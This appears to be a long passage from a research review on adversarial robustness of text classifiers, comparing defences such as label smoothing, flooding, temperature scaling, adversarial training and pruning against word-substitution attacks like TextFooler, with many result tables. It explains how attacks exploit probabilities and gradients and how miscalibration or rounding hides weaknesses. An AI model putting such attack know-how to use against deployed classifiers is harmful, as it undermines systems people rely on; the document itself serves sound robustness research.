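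The large gains under SemAttack may overstate how much smoothing improves robustness. On Yelp, SemAttack, which uses the model's gradients, flipped 36% of the smoothed model's correct predictions, while TextFooler, which uses only its output probabilities, flipped 93%. The two attacks draw on different substitutes, so the comparison isn't exact. But SemAttack did much worse despite having more information about the model, so the gradients may be a poor guide to which substitutions would change a prediction.

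### How confidence can hide a weakness

Changing a model's confidence can make it look robust without changing its predictions. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 5, which gives it a probability of 0.993. Deleting "contrived" reduces the margin to 3 and the probability to 0.953, while deleting "totally" reduces them to 4 and 0.982, so TextFooler ranks "contrived" as more important.

Dividing all the scores by 0.01 makes the margins 500, 300 and 400. In the number format that most neural networks use, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. Both deletions therefore appear to have no effect, and the attack cannot rank the words. The division doesn't change the predicted class for any text, so every adversarial example still works, but the attack is much less likely to find one.

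Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this with DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, the film-review dataset that other papers call MR. They compared the ordinary model with an overconfident copy whose scores had been rescaled. The correlation between the two models' word rankings was only 0.28 for the PWWS attack and 0.29 for TextFooler. Accuracy under TextFooler was 17.8% for the ordinary model and 54.4% for the overconfident copy.

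Training can produce the same effect by accident. DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training developed for images, rescales every update to the same length. Ordinary updates shrink as the error approaches zero, which slows the growth of the scores, but updates of constant length keep pushing the scores apart. The DDi-AT model had an average confidence of 99.97%. When Raina and colleagues added this rescaling to ordinary training and to two other kinds of adversarial training, the resulting models became just as overconfident.

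### Recalibrating before the test

In their check, the tester uses ordinary labelled texts to find a temperature at which the model's confidence roughly matches how often it is right, and then attacks this recalibrated copy. Any text that fools the copy also fools the original, since both always predict the same class. The results on Rotten Tomatoes were:

| Model | Clean | TextFooler: before | After recalibration | DeepWordBug: before | After recalibration |
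|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Same model, scores scaled up | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary training, normalised updates | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD, normalised updates | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |

PGD is a standard method of adversarial training, applied here to the embeddings. Accuracies that had seemed about three times as high as the ordinary model's fell almost to its level. Without normalised updates, the accuracy of PGD and FreeLB did not change under the check, but their gains under TextFooler had been only about two points.

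Scaling the scores down until the model was barely 50% confident raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 17.8% to 21.0% on Rotten Tomatoes, but from 31.6% to 59.2% on AG-News. Recalibrating the underconfident model on ordinary texts didn't remove the illusion of robustness, so Raina and colleagues searched for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage. That brought accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes back to 17.8%.

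Reusing adversarial texts made against an ordinary model is a simpler check, but it detects much less. Texts that TextFooler made against the ordinary DeBERTa reduced DDi-AT's accuracy to 52.5%, only slightly below the 56.5% from attacking it directly, whereas recalibration reduced it to 18.4%. A defence can therefore do well on another model's adversarial texts even when most of its apparent robustness comes from miscalibration.

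### Why train at a high temperature?

Raina and colleagues propose applying a temperature during training as a defence. A temperature added afterwards is easy to undo because it only rescales the final scores. During training, it affects every update, so it can change what the earlier layers learn. In their explanation, the model compensates for the flattened probabilities by pushing the class scores further apart, which makes it harder for an attacker to close the gap.

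That explanation is incomplete, because multiplying the last layer's weights by 200 would widen the gap just as well without making the model more robust. Any real gain in robustness must come from how training widens the gap, and Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

The experiments are more convincing because every figure is measured after recalibration. This matters here, since a model trained at a high temperature would otherwise be extremely overconfident. The table shows, for each dataset, one of the better temperatures that left clean accuracy nearly intact:

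| Dataset | T | Clean: T = 1 | Clean: high T | TextFooler: T = 1 | TextFooler: high T | DeepWordBug: T = 1 | DeepWordBug: high T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 200 | 88.6% | 87.6% | 18.8% | 26.8% | 21.1% | 35.2% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 10 | 83.7% | 84.2% | 5.4% | 9.2% | 11.6% | 13.5% |
| QNLI | 50 | 93.2% | 93.0% | 20.7% | 23.5% | 17.9% | 19.8% |
| MRPC | 10 | 87.5% | 88.2% | 38.8% | 43.9% | 33.5% | 35.0% |
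| Emotion (tweets, six emotions) | 20 | 92.7% | 92.8% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 8.2% | 8.5% |

The gain under TextFooler is clear on Rotten Tomatoes and CoLA. On QNLI and MRPC it is no larger than the usual variation between training runs, and on Emotion there is no gain. Raising the temperature to 200 on Emotion did increase accuracy under TextFooler to 11.8%, but clean accuracy fell to 85.7%. AG-News didn't follow the general pattern either, for reasons Raina and colleagues could not explain. The best temperature also varies by dataset. On MRPC, T = 50 reduced accuracy under TextFooler to 31.9%, well below the result with no temperature.

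On Rotten Tomatoes, the high temperature also improved four kinds of adversarial training. Combined with FreeLB, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.5% to 25.2%. The only decline was in a model trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings, whose accuracy under DeepWordBug fell from 37.4% to 36.4%.

### Which gains have passed the check?

Of the three objectives, only training-time temperature scaling has passed a recalibration test, and its gains are much smaller than those claimed for Flooding-X. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues describe such a test. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compare all three objectives and rank temperature scaling highest. Their evaluation procedure doesn't mention recalibration, although temperature scaling needs it most.

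Part of the label smoothing result would probably hold after temperature rescaling. With two classes, a larger fall in the margin always means a larger fall in the probability, whatever the temperature. Rescaling can therefore change TextFooler's choices only through rounding, which is not an issue for a model trained towards a confidence of 0.775. The modest gains on SST-2 and Yelp under TextFooler should remain unchanged. The gains on AG-News are less certain because temperature affects the ranking of words when there are four classes, and the gains under SemAttack remain doubtful because that attack depends on gradients.

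The effect of flooding is harder to predict because it limits only a batch's average error, so a flooded model can be extremely confident about most texts as long as it is badly wrong about a few. It is easy to measure whether Flooding-X produces such models, and a recalibrated test would help to explain why two teams got such different results.

Even after recalibration, an attack can fail on a model that is still vulnerable. Suppose each positive word adds 2.2 to the margin, so a review with three of them has a margin of 6.6. With a target of 0.9, label smoothing gives that review a loss of 0.66, twice the minimum of 0.33. Training therefore favours a model whose margin levels off at 2.2 however many positive words there are. Deleting any one of the three words then leaves the margin unchanged, so a greedy attack can't use deletions to find which words matter. Changing the temperature doesn't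 help, because it only rescales a margin that stays the same after each deletion. An attacker who replaces all three words may still succeed, so testing for this weakness requires a search that tries combinations of changes.

### Is a looser fit a limit on complexity?

None of the three objectives reduces capacity, since the network can still represent the same functions. Flooding comes closest to a limit because it can stop a model from memorising. If 2% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong at random, even an ideal model has an average loss of about 0.1, so a flood level of 0.1 stops training near the point where the model would begin to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke's law applies only to models whose loss falls below this level. In Zhu and Rao's experiments, higher flood levels kept training accuracy below 100%, so the models did not fit some of the adversarial training data.

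Label smoothing doesn't stop a model from fitting its labels. A model can minimise the smoothed error by giving the labelled class a probability of 0.9 on every training text, including the mislabelled ones. Sanyal and colleagues' result on label noise therefore applies to this model, as it does to any classifier that fits every training label. Smoothing does keep the scores small, but as in the one-parameter sentiment model, shrinking the margin and the sensitivity together doesn't protect the model. A model whose margin levels off may be more robust, but levelling off, like the rounding in Nakkiran's first task, is a more complicated operation than addition.

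Temperature scaling made DeBERTa less constrained, judging by the size of its outputs. Raina and colleagues found that the model's scores spread over a much wider range after training at T = 100 than after ordinary training. Yet temperature scaling is the only one of the three objectives whose robustness gains have remained after recalibration.

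## How do these objectives compare with each other and with adversarial training?

Published figures rarely allow a ranking of defences, because each team chooses its own attack settings and test texts. In 2025, Wang and Lin trained eight defences on the same data and attacked them in the same way. Temperature scaling did best by a wide margin, label smoothing was a distant second and adversarial training barely helped. But most of temperature scaling's lead is probably an artefact of overconfidence, and older experiments suggest that the adversarial training was too weak.

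### One set-up for eight defences

The benchmark covers six datasets. SST-2 and MR contain short film reviews. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in SciTail whether one sentence follows from another. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of commonsense about social situations and everyday facts. The main models are the base sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. BGE-M3, a newer and larger embedding model, serves as an extra check on the first four datasets.

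Wang and Lin attacked every text in the test sets with TextFooler and TextBugger, using the default settings of the TextAttack software. They compared three kinds of adversarial training on embeddings (PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT) with Flooding-X, label smoothing, its adversarial variant and temperature scaling at T = 10. The eighth defence, TTSO++, is their own version of temperature scaling. These are the results for BERT on two datasets, as shares of all test texts:

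| Training | SST-2: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | MRPC: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% | 84.40% | 2.32% | 3.25% |
| PGD | 92.64% | 8.73% | 34.27% | 84.06% | 9.86% | 11.25% |
| FreeLB | 91.98% | 8.57% | 31.80% | 85.45% | 11.48% | 11.65% |
| TA-VAT | 92.64% | 10.71% | 34.32% | 84.29% | 8.70% | 10.43% |
| Flooding-X | 89.84% | 11.64% | 30.37% | 82.67% | 7.48% | 7.88% |
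| Label smoothing | 91.76% | 12.25% | 39.21% | 84.52% | 6.32% | 7.36% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21% | 15.54% | 39.37% | 82.96% | 5.97% | 7.83% |
| Temperature scaling | 91.71% | 41.63% | 50.85% | 83.77% | 41.62% | 39.71% |
| TTSO++ | 91.76% | 43.27% | 53.27% | 83.48% | 42.49% | 40.92% |

The next table shows the average gain over ordinary training, in percentage points, across the four models and the four datasets other than SIQA and CSQA. These averages, calculated from the published results, are steadier than the individual results. The training times are for RoBERTa on three of the datasets, as multiples of the time for ordinary training.

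| Training | Gain under TextFooler | Gain under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.1 to 10.2 |
| FreeLB | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 to 3.1 |
| TA-VAT | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2.6 to 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Label smoothing | 5.8 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 6.2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 31.2 | 24.6 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 32.9 | 25.8 | 1.1 |

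Label smoothing has the most consistent record of the modest methods. It raised accuracy under attack in all 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and changed clean accuracy by about a point at most. The gains ranged from 0.5 points for BGE-M3 on MRPC under TextFooler to 14.8 for DeBERTa on SST-2 under TextBugger. All four tasks have two classes, so recalibration should leave the TextFooler gains largely intact, for the reason given in the previous section.

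Under TextFooler, Flooding-X did better than ordinary training in eight of the 16 combinations, worse in seven and the same in one. Wang and Lin describe it as consistently worse than the other defences, which is a little harsh, since it helped BERT on all four datasets and beat all three kinds of adversarial training on SST-2 under TextFooler. But its result there, 11.64%, is far below the 34.9% that Liu and colleagues reported when they introduced the method.

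The differences are smaller on SciTail. Under TextFooler, BERT kept 44.45% accuracy with ordinary training, 52.21% with TA-VAT, 52.02% with temperature scaling and 54.47% with TTSO++. On the commonsense tests, which Wang and Lin ran only with RoBERTa and TextFooler, the attack did less damage even without a defence. With ordinary training, it lowered accuracy on SIQA from 71.24% to 57.98%. Accuracy under attack was 59.21% with temperature scaling, 62.33% with TA-VAT and 63.01% with TTSO++. On CSQA, it was between 46.76% and 50.89% for all the defences, compared with 48.24% for ordinary training. CSQA has 1,221 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 2.8 points either way, so it can hardly distinguish the methods.

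### How much of temperature scaling's lead is real?

Raina and colleagues tested temperature scaling on MR with the same three base models, the same attack and the same temperature of 10. Unlike Wang and Lin, who describe no such step, they recalibrated each model's confidence before attacking it. The gains shrink to a fraction:

| Model on MR, under TextFooler | Benchmark: ordinary | Benchmark: T = 10 | Recalibrated: ordinary | Recalibrated: T = 10 |
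|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.9% | 35.3% | 21.0% | 25.9% |
| RoBERTa | 6.8% | 42.4% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| DeBERTa | 9.9% | 47.8% | 18.8% | 23.2% |

The gains are 31 to 38 points in the benchmark but four to five in the recalibrated tests. Skipping recalibration probably explains most of the difference. A DeBERTa model trained at T = 200 kept 56.6% accuracy when Raina and colleagues attacked it without recalibration, but only 26.8% after they recalibrated it. The ordinary models also differ between the two studies, so other settings must have differed too.

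The query counts also support this. For RoBERTa on SST-2, TextBugger used an average of 49 queries per text against adversarial label smoothing, which kept 52.5% accuracy, and 102 against temperature scaling, which kept 56.8%. Wang and Lin treat a higher count as a sign that a model is harder to attack, but the count could also be higher because the attack gets no useful signal. If no substitution seems to lower the probability of the correct class, a greedy attack keeps the original word and moves on. The text then stays close to the original, so the similarity filter rejects fewer of the later candidates and the attack uses more queries to test them.

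Wang and Lin attribute the success of temperature scaling to better calibration. That seems backwards if they ran the trained models at the usual temperature of 1, because training at T = 10 then makes them extremely overconfident.

Their own variant, TTSO++, gives each text a separate temperature during training:

T = T_base + α H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes have equal probability. The paper first describes the method as lowering the temperature for uncertain predictions, but in the formula and the later discussion, the temperature rises. The direction matters little with T_base = 10 and α = 0.5, because the entropy for two classes can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so the temperature only varies between 10 and 10.35.

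A change that small should have almost no effect. In the recalibrated tests on MR, doubling the temperature from 10 to 20 changed DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by 0.1 points. Yet TTSO++ beats plain temperature scaling in all 32 combinations, by about 1.5 points on average, which is too consistent to be chance. The entropy term may also change the model during training, or TTSO++ may have been tuned more carefully. In either case, TTSO++ needs the same recalibration check before its higher accuracy counts as a gain in robustness.

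### Why adversarial training did better in 2021

The earlier benchmark, *Searching for an Effective Defender*, gives a very different picture of adversarial training. Li and colleagues compared ten existing defences and their own FreeLB++ on BERT, using AG-News and IMDB. Flooding-X, the label smoothing study and temperature scaling as a text defence all came later, so the two benchmarks share only the three kinds of adversarial training. These are the gains under TextFooler, in percentage points:

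| Training | 2021: AG-News | 2021: IMDB | 2025: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.7 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| FreeLB | 12.5 | 19.1 | 1.7 |
| TA-VAT | 11.9 | 17.9 | 3.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 32.4 | 35.0 | not tested |

FreeLB++ was not the best defence in every test. Under BERT-Attack on AG-News, its accuracy was 41.8%, compared with 43.9% for ordinary FreeLB and 49.5% for RanMASK, which averages predictions over copies of a text with random words masked.

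Limits on the attacks explain part of the gap between the benchmarks. For a typical AG-News item of 44 words, the 2021 rules allow an attack to change about 13 words and make at most 2,200 queries. Li and colleagues set such limits because no defence can resist an attack that may change every word. TextFooler as originally designed does not limit the share of words it changes. In the 2025 benchmark, it drives most ordinary models' accuracy below 10% on the sentiment and paraphrase tasks, so a mild improvement may not show up against it.

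The same attack can vary in strength between papers. Under TextFooler, an ordinary BERT model on MR keeps 3.9% accuracy in Wang and Lin's tests, 11.5% in the paper that introduced the attack, and 21.0% in Raina and colleagues' tests.

The adversarial training was also weaker in 2025. Li and colleagues varied how far PGD could shift the embeddings, and accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% with a limit of 0.01 to 43.6% with 0.1 and 45.2% with 1. Wang and Lin set the limit at 1 but used five steps of 0.03 from a random start of size 0.05, so a shift could not exceed 0.2. FreeLB++ resisted attacks best with 30 steps, which could reach 0.95 with the same step size and random start. The 2025 benchmark uses the software from the 2021 one but leaves out its best defence. It also includes five strengths of label smoothing, but all three kinds of adversarial training run at default settings.

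Rankings also depend on whether a defence uses the same synonym list as the attacker. Li and colleagues tested defences with separate lists and then with a shared one. On AG-News under TextFooler, sharing the list raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points. SAFER, which averages predictions over copies of the text with random synonyms, rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC, which both train on the region of embedding space spanned by a word and its synonyms. Wang and Lin avoid the problem by excluding defences that need a synonym list.

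They also criticise the common practice of attacking only a sample of the test texts. This probably matters less than the other differences, since Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts per dataset and the whole MR test set has only 1,066. Variation between training runs may be a larger source of error. Raina and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three runs for DeBERTa trained at T = 200, but the result tables in both benchmarks give a single figure for each model.

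### Penalties and adversarial training under the same search

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared a regulariser with adversarial training more directly in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. They trained BERT with PGD on the embeddings and, separately, with a smoothness penalty like the one in SMART. Both methods use the same kind of search, but the penalty compares the output for the shifted input with the original output instead of the label.

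They also tried training on real word substitutions, and back-translation, which rewords a text by translating it into another language and back. The robustness figures are average attack success rates over TextFooler, BAE, PSO and a cheaper attack called A2T, so lower is better:

| Training | Attack success: MR | Attack success: IMDB | Clean: MR | Clean: IMDB | Minutes on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
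| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | 79 |
| PGD on embeddings | 60.5% | 66.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 158 |
| Smoothness penalty | 61.5% | 71.4% | 86.5% | 93.2% | 163 |
| A2T substitutions | 56.1% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 92.6% | 1,601 |
| BERT-Attack substitutions | 56.1% | 52.6% | 84.6% | 92.6% | 1,495 |
| Back-translation | 56.5% | 41.6% | 85.0% | 93.4% | 211 |

The smoothness penalty did slightly worse than PGD on MR and clearly worse on IMDB, where both left the model easier to attack than ordinary training did. However, Altinisik and colleagues limited the shifts to a length of 0.003, less than a third of the smallest limit Li and colleagues tried. The experiment shows that shifts this small don't help much with either method, but it doesn't show how the methods compare when the shifts are large enough to be useful.

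Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on altered words gives the best robustness. Their averages narrowly support this on MR, but on IMDB back-translation has by far the lowest attack success rate, even though it involves no attack during training and takes about an eighth of the time. They suggest that long reviews make it easier to generate varied and useful rewordings.

### What the defender has to know and pay for

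Training on real substitutions is slow because each altered text requires a search. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T to make this search faster. A2T ranks all the words with one gradient calculation instead of deleting them one at a time, and uses a smaller network to check that the substitutions preserve the meaning. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

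Yoo and Qi also found that they needed altered versions of only about 20% of the training texts in each pass. At the speeds they measured, attacking all 20,000 training reviews with TextFooler would take four days per pass, while attacking a fifth of them with A2T would take under seven hours. Training against A2T also lowered the success rate of a variant in which a language model proposes the replacement words, and training against that variant lowered A2T's success rate. So the defender doesn't have to guess the exact attack, though both of these attacks swap words.

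The defences differ as much in what they require as in how long they take:

| Defence | What the defender must supply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on word substitutions | An attack and a source of substitutes | About 12 to 20 times the training time |
| Training on shifted embeddings | A step size and a number of steps | About 2 to 10 times the training time |
| Interval bound propagation | The list of permitted substitutes and a suitable network | Lower clean accuracy; loose bounds in deep networks |
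| Growth Bound Matrix, LipsLev | Bounds derived for each type of network | A restricted choice of networks |
| SAFER, RanMASK | A synonym list for SAFER, none for RanMASK | Many predictions for each text |
| Flooding, label smoothing, temperature scaling | One setting | At most 1.3 times the training time |

For SAFER and RanMASK, Li and colleagues averaged over 100 copies of each AG-News item and 16 of each IMDB review, so these methods require extra computation every time someone uses the classifier.

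If the defender chooses the single setting in the last row by running a particular attack, such as TextFooler, the defence is partly tuned to that attack. Raina and colleagues found that this matters little for temperature scaling, because accuracy peaked at similar temperatures under all four of their attacks.

Later in 2025, Wang and colleagues, including both of the benchmark's authors, described regularisers as needing little computation but adding limited robustness. Their examples include InfoBERT, flooding and label smoothing but not temperature scaling. The benchmark supports that description if the uncorrected temperature results are excluded.

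### What the benchmark leaves out

Wang and Lin tested none of the sensitivity penalties or bottlenecks, and the 2021 benchmark includes only InfoBERT. No single test therefore covers all four meanings of complexity, and the 2025 benchmark's ranking applies only to methods that change how closely a model fits its labels.

They also did not adapt the attacks to the defences. For temperature scaling, the obvious adaptation would be recalibration, and for label smoothing, a search over combinations of words.

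The attacks are also old. Wang and Lin chose them because TextAttack includes only methods from before 2021 and its main alternative, OpenAttack, has none from after 2020. Newer threats don't always resemble word substitution. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that PGD and adversarial training against two standard gradient-guided attacks do not reliably protect scoring models (such as those that rank search results) from content injected into a text. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains and sometimes made the models less robust.

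Certified defences are missing too. *AdaptDel* (2025) compares several that classify copies of a text with random parts deleted. Under five attacks, these methods stayed highly robust on two of the three datasets, while FreeLB was vulnerable to some word substitutions. Such results may partly reflect weakened attacks, because combining many predictions can leave an attack without useful probabilities to guide its search, as SAFER's vote did on AG-News. The certificates don't depend on whether an attack's search works.

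Finally, no one checked whether the benchmark's altered texts keep their meaning. That matters for SST-2 and MR, because Zang and colleagues found that readers often didn't give altered film-review sentences their original label. Stricter filters change the results considerably. In Altinisik and colleagues' tests on MR, TextFooler succeeded against ordinary BERT 82.1% of the time, while A2T, which has tighter limits on meaning, succeeded 33.8% of the time. Part of that difference comes from A2T's simpler search, but some of TextFooler's successes are probably reviews whose sentiment changed.

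## Do models with fewer adjustable parameters, or much larger ones, resist text changes better?

Parameter count is the most literal measure of complexity. A designer can limit it by removing weights or fine-tuning only some of them, and can also keep the weights small. Theory doesn't settle whether this makes a model more resistant to text changes, since some theorems link resistance to small weights and others link it to many parameters. Experiments on models of BERT's size show more clearly that removing weights doesn't by itself make a classifier harder to fool, but that it can if the weights to remove are chosen while the model is under attack.

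### What each technique constrains

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the training data offset the decay. In fine-tuning the effect can be tiny. With a step size of 0.00003 and a decay rate of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink a weight that receives no other update by about 0.3%.

Dropout randomly switches off hidden units during training, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. All the units are active again afterwards, and the model has as many parameters as before.

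Pruning permanently sets chosen weights to zero. A training objective can encourage this with an L0 penalty, which counts the nonzero weights. For weights of 0.5, 0 and −2, the count is 2. Shrinking −2 to −0.2 doesn't lower the count, although it would lower a penalty on the size of the weights.

Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, limits how training may change the model. In the formulation that *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2023) gives, the pretrained weight matrix W stays fixed and training learns only a correction:

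W_new = W + AB

A has h rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. For a matrix with h = k = 768 and a correction with r = 8, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. But nothing limits the size of those numbers, so a small r doesn't guarantee a small response to a changed word.

There seems to be no published experiment that varies only weight decay and then attacks the resulting text classifiers. Zhu and Rao varied it within adversarial training, where it helped little. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) reports that 50% dropout did not stop attacks built from the words that most strongly indicate a class. The paper's explanation is that these attacks don't depend on overfitting.

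LoRA makes almost no difference to robustness. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran a synonym attack on IMDB classifiers built from T5 and OPT language models. With and without LoRA, respectively, accuracy under attack was 15.4% and 15.0% for T5-770m (770 million parameters), 75.2% and 74.5% for OPT-1.3b, and 76.5% and 77.4% for OPT-2.7b. In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, Yang and Liu (2022) report that prefix-tuning, which adjusts only extra vectors that it adds to each attention layer, lacks robustness to text attacks.

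### Which weights to remove

A "lottery ticket" is a part of a network that, when trained alone, about matches the accuracy of the whole. The usual way to find one is to remove the smallest weights repeatedly. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, searched BERT for parts that also resist attacks:

1. Fine-tune BERT, then multiply each weight by a mask, a number between 0 and 1.
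2. Train the masks to minimise the error under attack plus λ times the expected share of masks that aren't zero. The attack shifts the embeddings, as in adversarial training.
3. Remove the weights whose masks have the lowest expected values.
4. Return the remaining weights to their pretrained values and fine-tune them in the ordinary way, without an attack.

Gradient descent can't reduce a count directly because a small change to a weight usually leaves the count the same. The method therefore draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each mask, from a distribution that training can shift. It rescales the number to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips it to between 0 and 1. Draws below about 0.08 become exactly 0, and the probability of such a draw changes smoothly during training.

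The experiment includes other ways of removing the same share of weights, which makes it possible to separate the effect of having fewer weights from the effect of choosing them well. These are the accuracies under TextFooler, averaged over five training runs:

| Version of BERT | IMDB, 20% removed | AG-News, 40% removed | SST-2, 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, ordinary training | 12.2% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
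| All weights, FreeLB | 27.2% | 24.3% | 14.4% |
| Random weights removed | 7.4% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Smallest weights removed | 7.2% | 11.0% | 4.1% |
| Smallest weights removed, adversarial objective | 15.1% | 16.1% | 6.2% |
| Masks trained without an attack | 5.4% | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| Masks trained under attack | 55.6% | 28.5% | 26.7% |

Every method that did not use attacks made BERT easier to fool, so the sparsity penalty alone is not a defence. These methods lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.1 points, except for an 8.8-point drop when weights were removed at random on SST-2. Robustness improves only when the search for masks includes an attack, which makes the method a kind of adversarial training that can change only which weights are kept.

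Even then, the network may not need to be smaller. Zheng and colleagues also tested a full-size BERT that kept the pretrained values for the chosen weights and used random values for the rest. After ten epochs of fine-tuning instead of three, it reached 27.5% on SST-2, slightly above the pruned network, and 24.6% on AG-News, but only 18.6% on IMDB. Most of the gain on SST-2 and AG-News thus seems to come from discarding particular pretrained values, though the comparison did not include an ordinary BERT trained for ten epochs.

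The figures for the robust tickets are probably somewhat optimistic, because Zheng and colleagues tried removing between 10% and 90% of the weights and reported the most robust result, and they describe no recalibration check. As they removed more weights, robustness first rose, then fell faster than clean accuracy, and finally dropped to the level of an ordinary lottery ticket. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review that covers pruning in neural networks generally, describes a similar pattern, in which moderate pruning sometimes helps but heavier compression can reduce robustness before it reduces accuracy.

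### Which weights to update

A gentler restriction keeps all the weights but lets each training step change only some of them. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *ROSE*, choose these weights with two criteria:

- The network processes each text twice, with different units dropped. Weights that strongly affect the difference between the two sets of probabilities stay frozen for that step.
- For each weight, the method compares the current gradient g with its running average m by computing |0.1 × |g|/|m| − 1|, with the usual optimiser setting. Weights with high values stay frozen.

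The second criterion should hold back abrupt updates, but the published formula doesn't quite do so. A steady gradient, equal to its average, scores 0.9, while one ten times its average scores 0, which counts as the safest.

Because the frozen weights differ from step to step, ROSE doesn't reduce the number of parameters in the finished model or fix in advance which ones training can change. Jiang and colleagues tested it on four tasks from GLUE and on the fixed adversarial texts for the same tasks in Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE). The table averages the published accuracies over the four tasks:

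| Fine-tuning | RoBERTa-base: GLUE | AdvGLUE | RoBERTa-large: GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 24.8% | 92.2% | 55.4% |
| Child-Tuning | 88.4% | 22.6% | 92.0% | 53.7% |
| R-Drop | 90.1% | 31.4% | 92.4% | 55.2% |
| SMART | 89.2% | 35.3% | 92.2% | 60.0% |
| FreeLB | 89.6% | 37.1% | 92.7% | 59.2% |
| ROSE, both criteria | 88.9% | 41.1% | 91.9% | 64.3% |

The most useful comparison is with Child-Tuning, which also updates only a subset of the weights but picks those most informative for the task. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the adversarial texts. As with pruning, ROSE's benefit seems to come from the robustness criterion. A version of ROSE that froze random weights would test this more directly, but the comparison doesn't include one.

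R-Drop penalises the difference between two dropout passes in the training objective. It improved the smaller model by 6.6 points but did not help the larger one. Adding ROSE's method of selecting which weights to update raised R-Drop's average on the adversarial texts to 38.8% for the smaller model and 59.6% for the larger, so the selection provides a benefit that the penalty doesn't.

Two features of the test weaken the case for ROSE. The result depends on giving the two criteria equal weight. With the other four weightings, RoBERTa-base reached only about 31% to 35% on the adversarial texts. The texts are also fixed, so no attack searched for ROSE's weak points. Raina and colleagues showed that a miscalibrated model can do well on texts made to fool another model.

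The largest difference in the table is between the two model sizes. RoBERTa-large has about three times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base, and with ordinary fine-tuning it did better on the adversarial texts than RoBERTa-base did with any defence.

### Compressed models and rounded weights

Shrinking BERT usually makes it easier to attack. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, tested compressed versions on the inference task MNLI. Under the TextFooler attack, the original kept 8.1% accuracy, a version cut to six layers kept 4.4%, and DistilBERT, a six-layer model trained to imitate BERT, kept 5.9%. Removing 45% of the attention heads raised accuracy to 9.1%, but it fell to 7.2% after further fine-tuning. *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (2024) reports the same tendency on film reviews under BERT-Attack. BERT-large lost the least accuracy,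 and TinyBERT, the smallest model, lost the most.

Quantisation, which keeps the same number of weights but stores each one with fewer bits, is the exception. When Xu and colleagues rounded BERT's weights to 8 bits after training, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 8.1% to 40.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.7%. Fine-tuning the rounded model brought accuracy under attack back down to 7.1%.

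Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as a regulariser. Like extreme confidence, it may also blur the small changes in probability that TextFooler uses to rank words and substitutes. An attacker could get round this by using the unrounded model to guide the search and testing each candidate on the rounded one. *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (2024) also reports large gains in robustness for BERT and DistilBERT. But when Yang and colleagues tested T5-770m and OPT-1.3b, accuracy under attack differed by less than two points between the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

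### Robustness from 60 million to 14 billion parameters

Yang and colleagues' synonym attack follows the model's gradients. It computes how the error changes with each word's embedding, collects similar words, and picks the substitute that moves the text furthest along the gradient. These are some of the accuracies under attack:

| Model | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| T5-60m | 12.6% | 24.2% |
| T5-770m | 15.4% | 5.3% |
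| T5-3b | 32.6% | 15.6% |
| OPT-125m | 66.4% | 74.1% |
| OPT-1.3b | 75.2% | 82.3% |
| OPT-13b | 80.2% | 78.7% |
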